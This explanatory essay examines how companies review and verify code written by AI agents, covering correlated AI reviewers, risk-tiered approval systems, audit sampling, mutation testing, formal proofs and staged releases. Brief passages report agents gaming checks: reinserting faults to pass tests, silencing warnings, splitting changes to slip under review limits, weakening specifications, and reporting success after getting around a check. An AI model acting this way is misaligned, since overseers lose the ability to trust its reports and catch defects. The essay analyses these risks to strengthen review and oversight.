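A company might add more AI reviewers to catch more mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer.

Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent voters would be worth as much as the panel:

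effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, a panel of nine judges is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Rewording the prompt barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Giving the more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. On two other sets of questions, the best single model clearly beat the panel.

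Kohli didn't test code review and warns that the correlation may be different there. An approval gate can also block a change if any reviewer objects, instead of using a majority vote, and then an extra reviewer can't increase the number of missed defects.

But that rule has a limit too. Suppose every model misses the same 20 per cent of defects, and each model separately misses 12.5 per cent of the rest (the numbers are invented):

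| AI reviewers | Defects that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 21.3% |
| 3 | 20.2% |
| 9 | 20.0% |

The second reviewer is worth having, but the other seven add almost nothing except cost and false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 10 per cent of good changes, nine reviewers together block 61 per cent of them. Someone then has to deal with the objections, but is more likely to start ignoring them.

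### Is a human reviewer more independent?

People seem to share fewer errors with one another than AI models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. That comparison slightly favors the humans, because the same annotators supplied the correct answers. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

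These figures measure how much people resemble one another in the mistakes they make. None of these studies measured how often a human misses the faults that a coding agent makes, which is the important question for four-eyes review of AI-written code.

A human reviewer probably has different blind spots from an AI model. A colleague may know about a business rule or an old outage that nobody mentioned in the prompt. Reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey often complained that AI-written changes lacked this kind of context. People's experience also varies, whereas every copy of a model has had the same training.

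However, some faults are hard for everyone to avoid. Knight and Leveson had students write programs for a missile problem, and Ron and colleagues gave the same problem to coding agents. In both cases, the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Language models also learned to program largely from code that people wrote, including its common mistakes. A human reviewer who asks an AI to review the change and passes on its verdict adds no independent check.

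A company could measure how often AI and human reviewers miss the same faults by collecting faults from its agents' past changes and giving them to both an AI reviewer and people who haven't seen them before. Suppose that out of 100 such faults, the AI misses 40 and a human misses 50. If their misses are unrelated, both miss about 20, and the human catches the other 20 that got past the AI. The human would catch 30 of the AI's misses if both missed only 10 faults, but just 5 if both missed 35, even though the human's overall miss rate is the same in each case.

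## Deciding which changes need a human reviewer

Companies whose agents write more code than people can read have to decide which changes can go live without a human reviewer. Several now sort changes by risk and assign human reviewers only to the riskier ones. Meta's system has merged more than 330,000 changes, most of them probably without anyone but the author reading them first. The weak point is the sorting, because a dangerous change misclassified as low-risk may go live without human review.

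### Should a person review every change?

SLSA's top level requires two people to agree to every change. At the other extreme, StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to servers and databases, forbids human code review when developing its own software.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, takes a position closer to StrongDM's but makes exceptions. Monperrus argues that mandatory human review of agents' code doesn't scale, because agents write faster than people read. The paper also argues that such review gives no real assurance, because an agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle errors, and a tired reviewer approves them when the tests pass. Monperrus would let a separate agent approve most bug fixes, small features and package updates. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named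 person must be legally accountable.

The argument about scale is sound, but the argument about assurance has weaker support. Monperrus claims that reviews of agents' code become rubber stamps, citing *Code reviews do not find bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), which long predates coding agents. Yu and colleagues' finding that approval rises with experience would be better evidence, but the rise could reflect either carelessness or earned trust. Even a reviewer who misses half of the faults provides some assurance.

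Monperrus also needs to show that AI reviewers are good enough to take over. Two of the studies Monperrus cites for this, from 2022 and 2023, concern the comments AI reviewers write and the kinds of defect they can detect, which doesn't establish how many defects they miss. Gemini Code Assist, for example, missed most of the defects in Pereira and colleagues' test despite its useful comments. Monperrus also cites agents' high scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems to fix, but the benchmark measures how well agents write code rather than how well they review it.

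Monperrus suggests reducing missed defects by requiring several agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree before a merge. In an experiment Monperrus co-authored, agents' programs failed together almost four times as often as expected by chance, so the reviewing agents would probably miss some of the same defects.

Monperrus wants people to keep overseeing changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This exception could apply to many of the changes the rule covers, since reviewers often complain that AI-written changes lack this kind of context. A sorting system also can't easily detect a requirement that nobody wrote down.

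Reviewing everything has the advantage that nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous. But suppose agents submit 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, and an AI reviewer catches half of the faults. People can then either skim all 100 changes and miss 70 per cent of the remaining faults, or read a third of the changes carefully and miss 30 per cent of the faults in those. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that people's misses are unrelated to the AI's.)

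| What people do | Faulty changes that get through |
|---|---|
| Skim everything | 3.5 |
| Read the riskiest third, which contains 60% of the faults | 2.9 |
| Read a third chosen at random | 3.8 |

Tiering catches more faults here than skimming every change only if the third that people read contains more than 43 per cent of the faults. A company whose risk score is poor at identifying faulty changes would do better to have its reviewers skim everything.

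### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

Meta calls its system RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Many of the changes it handles come from an AI agent that works from runbooks, which are saved instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Adams and colleagues describe what happens to such a change:

1. **Eligibility.** The runbook needs a clean record over the past 60 days: no production incidents, few reverts (changes that developers later undid), few rejections by people, and enough merged changes to judge by. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.
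2. **Safety checks.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting rules, and anything that needs additional reviews.
3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. By default, only the safest 20 per cent of changes qualify. For runbooks with a strong record, the safest 50 per cent do.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and looks for safe signals, such as added tests or better formatting, and risk signals, such as logic errors or security flaws. It accepts the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
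5. **Merge or escalation.** A change that passes every step merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer.

Some scripts involve no language model and make a completely specified change, such as replacing an old function name. Meta can approve such a script once and let its changes skip the risk score and the AI review. This is the same idea as approving automatic package updates as a class.

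The default is stricter for human-written changes than for agents' changes, with only the safest 5 per cent eligible. The author must also have a suitable role and belong to a team with an on-call rota. If the change passes, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards, unless it also passes stricter checks that waive the later review. The default is stricter for people because an engineer's next change could be almost anything, whereas a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly and builds up a record.

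Departments can adjust these thresholds. One has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI review, which removes one of the design's safeguards.

### RADAR's record

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. Domain experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

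RADAR picks the safest changes, which should have low rates whoever reviews them, so these impressive figures mostly show that the selection works. To find out what human review would have added, Meta would have to compare similar changes with and without it.

The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including the 38 per cent it didn't merge. Even if all the reverts and incidents came from the changes it did merge, those changes would still have a revert rate just over half that of other changes, and an incident rate about one thirty-first. Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how precise the incident rate is.

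Meta relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25 per cent of changes to the safest 50 per cent, and Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety. However, they don't publish separate rates for the changes that only the looser threshold admitted, which are the ones that matter. Changes handled by RADAR spent 35 per cent less time in review than changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, but a time can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so the figure presumably describes a ratio.

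PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning framework that began at Meta, plans a more cautious version of RADAR. PyTorch (2026) would let maintainers merge with automatic approval, without a second person, only if they already have the right to approve changes to the files in question. The project reasons that RADAR depends on trusting the author, and says it wants to keep its standard while speeding up changes that are already easy to review. The limit controls who can skip review, but it doesn't show that the maintainer has read what an agent wrote.

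### Copilot's approvals and OpenAI's blocking scan

Since September 2026, every review by GitHub's Copilot has included an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve. By default this opinion doesn't count towards the required approvals, but administrators can change that. An enterprise administrator can keep AI approvals off everywhere or let each organisation decide, and an organisation can leave the decision to individual repositories. Repository administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, so a team could let it approve documentation but not payment code. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

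Tibo Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding agent, said on a podcast that every pull request at OpenAI must go through an AI security scan and that the system automatically blocks any it flags, according to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*. The default for customers is less strict. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* tells them to request a review in a comment or turn on automatic reviews.

A scan that can block a change but not approve it is safer than an AI approver. At worst it wastes time, provided people don't read less carefully because of it. Someone must still be able to overrule false alarms, as Cloudflare's engineers can by commenting "break glass". Sottiaux expects AI to take over checking correctness and security, leaving people to discuss a change's purpose and whether it is worth making, preferably before anyone writes the code.

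### Claude Ship

Anthropic launched Claude Ship in beta in November 2026. According to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026), it combines three agents. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward fixes failing checks and responds to comments, but doesn't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals applies the team's rules on who must approve.

Claude Approvals does nothing until a repository contains a policy file. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that, once the service is set up, anyone who can merge that file into the main branch can turn approvals on. An owner of the company's Claude account can turn them off for the whole company. For example, the policy can require two people to approve changes to billing code and let Claude approve routine changes. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies.

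Anthropic's *Claude Ship* recommends starting in observe mode, in which Claude posts its decision but approves nothing. Even after observe mode ends, the check normally blocks a merge only if the company makes it a required check on GitHub.

The settings contain several traps for a company that wants a real second party:

- The author can count as one of the required people. A rule that asks for one person may therefore require nobody else, and a rule that asks for two may require only one colleague.
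- If the rule asks for no people, a change written by a bot can merge without anybody having looked at it.
- A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

The third is the most surprising, because the record would show an approval by an AI reviewer when the change had only matched a rule. Anthropic documents this and explains how to require a passing review first, but a company has to know to do so.

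Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, supports the idea but objects to the permissive starter policy because it leaves the files that steer a team's agents unguarded. Mawer also argues that classifiers, the AI models that judge a change's risk, should be able to add human reviewers but never remove them. This is a good rule for sensitive code, because a dangerous change misclassified as safe would otherwise go unreviewed, while a safe change misclassified as dangerous only takes up some of a reviewer's time. But applying the rule everywhere would lose much of the time saved on review, because a team would have to define every exemption in advance with fixed rules.

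Anthropic's Claude Code team lets a classifier decide which changes need a human reviewer. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes three tiers that require zero, one or two people, though some files always need a person. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. By that standard, someone who prompts an agent to write code can also be the only person to approve it, so the team has given up four-eyes review by two people for much of its code.

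From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. If the changes were exactly double and 40 per cent, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The count may also miss faulty features that the team switched off without reverting the code. The models and the rest of the review process were changing too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of using fewer human reviewers.

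Another objection is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) reports that a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. The data come from one developer's logs, and the rate for ordinary changes is probably lower because people are more likely to seek a second opinion on difficult ones. A second Claude review might also have found some of the bugs.

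Vercel tested its classifier before letting it affect merges. Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an initial phase in which the classifier's only visible output was a note with the risk rating. The company spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until the ratings were accurate enough. In the second phase, the agent explained each rating and engineers could mark it as incorrect. The agent started approving low-risk changes only after that. This sequence is sensible, but it tests whether the ratings match Vercel's own opinion of which changes are risky, and that opinion can also be wrong.

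### Amazon's temporary two-person rule

Amazon added human review in March 2026 after outages in its retail business. Business Insider reported that changes to about 335 critical systems would need two-person review for 90 days. The Financial Times linked the outages to AI-assisted changes and reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on such changes. Amazon disputed that link and denied the sign-off requirement.

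The two-person rule makes sense whichever account is right, because it depends on the system a change affects, not on who wrote the change. Amazon also doesn't have to identify AI-written code, which is difficult when agents work through people's user accounts. But a corrected spelling mistake in a critical system gets the same treatment as a new payment method, so a permanent rule that broad would soon fill the reviewers' queue with trivial changes.

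### How dangerous changes get into the low-risk tier

Tiers should depend on how much damage the affected code could do, with the size of the change as a secondary reason to add a reviewer. Claude Approvals can use the number of changed lines as a condition, but a small change can carry a large risk. A developer who cuts a shared time limit from 30 seconds to 3 changes one character and could make every service that relies on it fail. Line count is an even worse measure of risk for files of instructions for coding agents. One added sentence can affect everything the agents write afterwards, so Mawer's objection to leaving these files unguarded is serious.

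Even a predictive score that works well misses some harmful changes. As an example of what Meta's score aims for, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10 per cent of changes and catching 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. If 20 out of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, people would review 1,000 changes, including 12 of the harmful ones, and the other 8 would be among the 9,000 unflagged changes. The flagged changes would be more than 13 times as risky as the rest, so the score is useful, but 40 per cent of the incidents would still come from unflagged changes. RADAR's stricter thresholds and its AI review are meant to reduce that number.

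A score based on past changes may also be less accurate for code written by agents. If experienced engineers rarely caused incidents, changes under their names may be scored as safer, even though an agent now writes the code under their accounts. Neat formatting and thorough comments could also make the score too favorable. Companies should check the score's accuracy separately on agent-written changes. Meta's 60-day record for each runbook helps because it covers the agent's own work, but part of it becomes outdated whenever Meta changes the underlying model.

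Exempting changes from human review also removes information. Meta judges a runbook partly by how often people reject its changes. Once most of those changes merge automatically, people review fewer of them, so a low rejection rate is weaker evidence that the runbook is good.

Splitting a change into smaller ones can get around any size limit. Suppose changes of more than 150 lines need a human reviewer, and an agent submits a 600-line payment feature as six changes of 100 lines. Each may look harmless to a classifier that sees only that pull request, even if the fourth and sixth cause a fault when combined. This can happen without anyone intending it, because teams tell agents to keep changes small, and an agent that has learned which changes merge quickly might produce more of them.

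A company can make splitting changes less effective by adding up all the changes that belong to one task, or that the same agent makes to the same files within a week, and applying the limit to the total. The sixth payment change would then go to a person along with the other five. This won't catch every split change, since the parts can come from different tasks, but it removes the easiest way around the limit.

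### How many merged changes to audit

Mirage's staff read every change that merged on the AI's approval, but a larger company may be able to check only a sample. Small samples say little about rare failures. If a share p of the changes is harmful and an auditor recognises a harmful change with probability d, the chance of finding none in n audited changes is:

P(none found) = (1 − p × d)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, a company has to audit about 3 / (p × d) changes:

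| Harmful changes | Audits needed if the auditor recognises all of them | Audits needed if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports that the messaging company Customer.io had no production incidents in 500 AI-approved changes, while the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. But if one AI-approved change in 1,000 caused an incident, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 500. The result is strong evidence only against incident rates above about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, a company merging 100 changes every working day would have about three incidents a week.

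Even a very large company can learn little from a small random sample. If one in 10,000 of RADAR's merged changes were harmful, there would be about 33 harmful changes. To audit a 1 per cent sample, Meta would have to review more than 3,300 changes, and there would be about a 72 per cent chance that none of them were harmful.

Auditors can find more faults by concentrating on changes that only just qualified for the low-risk tier. They still need some random checks, because dangerous changes can also score far below the threshold. They can also plant known faults to test the AI reviewer without waiting for real failures. After an incident, auditors should look at every recent change of the same kind.

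A company could also randomly select some eligible changes for human review before merging them. This would give the fair comparison that RADAR's results lack, but it works better for ordinary bugs than for rare incidents. If skipping human review doubled the incident rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 changes, a company would need about 235,000 changes in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and people would have to review every change in one group.

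## Evidence that does not depend on reading the code

When nobody reads every line of a change, a company can still test it, analyse it with software tools, prove that it meets a specification, or release it to a few users first. These methods can catch faults that a tired reviewer would miss. But a person still has to decide what the software should do, and most of these methods may not catch a mistake in that decision.

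### Tests by the agent that wrote the code

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the agent that wrote the code also chooses the expected result, both can contain the same misunderstanding, as in the braking example.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests written independently. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. The study excluded the most obvious faults, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for typical code.

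*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a wrong test passes on the faulty code and still counts towards coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. When somebody later corrects the code, the test fails, and an agent told to make all the tests pass may put the fault back.

Even an agent that understands the task may test too little. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three small services that AI models had written correctly. A second agent, working in a fresh session, wrote tests that caught more of these faults than the first agent's tests did. Using a model from another provider for the second agent didn't improve the result.

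Song found little benefit from reviewing code in a new session. In Sion and April's study, the second agent instead wrote tests against the specification, which may explain why it did better. Its tests occasionally required the wrong behaviour, so when a test fails, someone has to check whether the test itself is wrong.

Comparing the program with software that the agent didn't write also helps. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, recommends this because a program can save data incorrectly and still read it back as expected if its reading code contains a matching mistake. Starting up the whole system also revealed defects that narrower tests had missed.

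### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass after a change, they may be too weak.

Suppose an agent writes a function for an infusion pump, to stop the pump from delivering a drug faster than a set maximum:

```
limit(requested, maximum):
    if requested > maximum: return maximum
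    otherwise: return requested
```

The agent's only test checks that limit(5, 10) returns 5. The table shows how three deliberate changes would affect that test and a second one.

| Change to the code | limit(5, 10) | limit(15, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| Replace > with < | 10 | 15 |
| Return the requested rate in both cases | 5 | 15 |
| Replace > with ≥ | 5 | 10 |

The agent's test catches the first change but not the second, which removes the limit. A test that checks that limit(15, 10) returns 10 would catch that change. No test can catch the third change, because it doesn't affect the result, so someone has to discard changes like this before judging the tests.

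Coverage is a much weaker measure. A test that calls limit(15, 10) and ignores the result runs the important line without checking anything. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) cites research on mature test suites that found gaps of up to 51 percentage points between the share of code the tests ran and the share they checked.

Mutation testing can't show that a test's expected results are right. An agent that misread the requirement can get a perfect score with tests that check for the wrong behavior. A person therefore has to approve what the tests should demonstrate.

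Sion and April propose writing a "Verification Contract" before anyone builds the software. Their example, for a service that stores documents, includes a guarantee that no user can get another user's documents through search, lists or exports. It leaves the approver to decide whether an administrator may read everything. The length of a contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code. Their experiment didn't use these contracts, so it doesn't show how well people review them.

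### What static analysis can rule out

Static analysis examines code without running it. The type checker built into many programming languages is the most familiar kind, and it rejects a program that tries to add a date to a price. Other tools can show that a program never divides by zero, never uses a variable before it has a value, and never reads beyond the end of a list. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for such checks. The method eliminates memory errors and faults that would crash the program.

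No tool can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether a given fault can occur. A tool that never misses a certain kind of fault can rule it out, but will raise some false alarms. A tool designed to avoid false alarms will miss some faults, so it can't rule them out. Many popular tools are designed this way and look for suspicious patterns, so a clean result from them is weaker evidence that a fault is absent.

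Static analysis works best on faults that would be wrong in any program. It would pass code that applies a discount twice, because that code is valid. It would also pass the braking agent's mistake, because 50 is a reasonable number of cycles. Developers can make some of these mistakes detectable, for example by giving milliseconds and cycles different types so that the tool rejects code that uses one in place of the other.

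The approver's job is to decide which rules apply and when to allow exceptions. Most tools let developers silence a warning with a comment in the code, and an agent told to clear all warnings may do that instead of fixing the problem. An approval gate should therefore require a person to approve new exceptions and any change to the tool's settings. In safety-critical work, the tool may also need qualification before its result can replace a required check.

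### Proving a small function correct

Testing the pump function on every input isn't practical. If each rate is a 32-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 18 quintillion. A proof can cover all of them at once.

The first step is a specification. Suppose the agent proposes that, for any two rates of zero or more:

0 ≤ result ≤ maximum

The agent's function meets this specification, but so does a function that always returns zero, which would stop the patient's medicine. A reviewer who notices the problem replaces the specification with two rules:

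- If requested ≤ maximum, then result = requested.
- If requested > maximum, then result = maximum.

The proof has two cases. When the requested rate is above the maximum, the code returns the maximum, as the second rule requires. Otherwise it returns the requested rate, as the first rule requires. These cases cover every pair of rates, so the function meets the specification for every input. A function that always returns zero no longer meets it. A program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof.

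The reviewer no longer has to read the code but must judge the rules. For example, perhaps a pump that receives an excessive rate should stop and sound an alarm instead of running at the maximum. The rules also don't ensure that the rest of the program supplies both rates in the same unit.

For a function this small, reading the specification takes as long as reading the code, but it saves time with larger programs. A sorting program can be long and intricate, but its specification is just that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order.

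### AI-written proofs in 2026

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. It has long been rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). Agents can now do much of that work.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude Code agents working in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The project contains 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a tool for machine-checked proofs. Most of those lines are proofs, which people don't need to read as long as Rocq accepts them and they prove the right main theorem. If the agents describe two parts of the system in conflicting ways, Rocq rejects the proof of that theorem. People still have to understand the theorem and the definitions it relies on.

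In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified software without human code review. Their programs check the answers of solvers, which search for solutions to logical problems and which many verification systems rely on. One checker was as fast as the fastest unverified equivalent. For the code the project evaluated, users of the verification tool Verus no longer had to trust its solver.

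The same paper warns that agents can "just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software". An agent could make a hard proof easy by weakening the specification or adding a convenient assumption. The project therefore protected its specifications and documented every remaining assumption. A company could similarly require a person to approve any change to the specifications or assumptions.

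Proofs missed some defects in the SPARK project. One encoder worked for only one set of parameters, and a step that derives encryption keys had parts in the wrong order but still passed every proof. Only weaker checks could catch such defects, including test data with known answers, trials with other software, and human review of the specifications. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Companies should keep testing verified software, especially when it must work with other people's programs.

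Specifications can also contradict themselves. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write both the code and the proofs for whole repositories, lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet. This exposes contradictions, but not a consistent specification that requires the wrong behavior, such as the first pump specification. A person has to notice that error, and can miss it by skimming a theorem as easily as by skimming a pull request.

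### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users, monitors what happens, and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. If something does, engineers roll back to the previous version. They may also have a feature flag, a switch that turns off new code without another release.

Releasing new code to a small share of users first suits many web services. Suppose an online shop with a million customers a day gives 1 per cent of them a new checkout that fails for one customer in 100. About 100 orders fail on the first day, compared with 10,000 if everyone had the new version. Engineers can spot the problem quickly and roll back, and most of the affected customers can order again.

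Now suppose a manufacturer has 20,000 infusion pumps in constant use and updates 200 of them for a day. The new version causes an overdose once in every 10,000 hours of use, on average. The 200 pumps run for 4,800 hours in total, so there is a 62 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong. The manufacturer then updates the rest and can expect about 48 overdoses the next day. (Both cases are invented.)

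A longer trial would be more likely to reveal the fault, but only by injuring a patient, and rolling back wouldn't undo the injury. The manufacturer needs strong evidence before the new version controls any patient's pump. It could get some by testing the pump without a patient, or by running the new version alongside the old one without letting it control anything. A staged release can then limit the number of injuries if that evidence is wrong.

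Some web faults can't be undone, such as leaking customers' data or sending money to the wrong account. For a staged release, a person should approve the size and length of each stage and the measurements that will stop the release. A change with a high risk score might start with fewer users.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

A staged release can reveal a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur during one of the stages. In July 2026, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that connect users to its email service. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months. On 12 November, the update brought down email and many other Microsoft services for almost 24 hours.

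Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the incident to a dormant defect in Windows and three conditions that occurred together. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems could normally have handled this combination.

Microsoft tests changes in laboratories and on small parts of its network first, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). But its load tests concentrated on older, weaker machines, and this defect was worse on newer, more powerful ones. A small first stage in July would probably not have revealed the defect either, unless Microsoft had put those servers under unusually heavy load.

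Rolling back recent updates had no effect because the faulty one was months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. Deployment can also be slow. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) reports that in a separate incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's servers. Microsoft wants to detect its most urgent security problems and fix them worldwide within an hour, which would leave little time to monitor each stage.

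Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes Microsoft as saying on 13 November that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft made the statement before finishing its review and didn't explain in it how its engineers wrote the July update. Staged release has the same limit whether people or agents wrote the update, since both can write code that contains dormant faults.

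### A healthcare platform whose operator didn't read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without formal software training who used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling, payroll, support for note-taking, and background tasks such as backups. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

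The operator described each feature and approved the agent's plan. After the agent wrote the code, the change went through tests and a review by another agent in a fresh session. The operator then tried the change on a private copy of the system before deciding whether to release it. She also controlled which lessons the agents could carry over to later sessions, and the agents had no access to live data.

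She told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had agents recreate known failures to confirm that the tests caught them, a targeted form of mutation testing. When the researchers compared the project's checks with four outside security references, the checks covered 69 of 84 items.

Trying out the platform worked well for features she could see, but the clearest failures were in parts that weren't visible to her. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting an error. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so if 10 of 100 checks never ran and the other 90 passed, the rate would be 100 per cent. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running task as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair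 it, disrupting the service.

The study can't show that the platform was secure, complied with health-privacy law, or had fewer defects than it would have had with ordinary code review. It covers one platform and one operator, who helped create both the software and the process for overseeing it. Covering 69 security items also doesn't show how well each check worked.

The operator both wrote the prompts and gave final approval, so this was not four-eyes review by two people. The agents that reviewed the code also came from the same family of models as the one that wrote it. A second person could have improved the review without reading any code, for example by trying to restore a backup.
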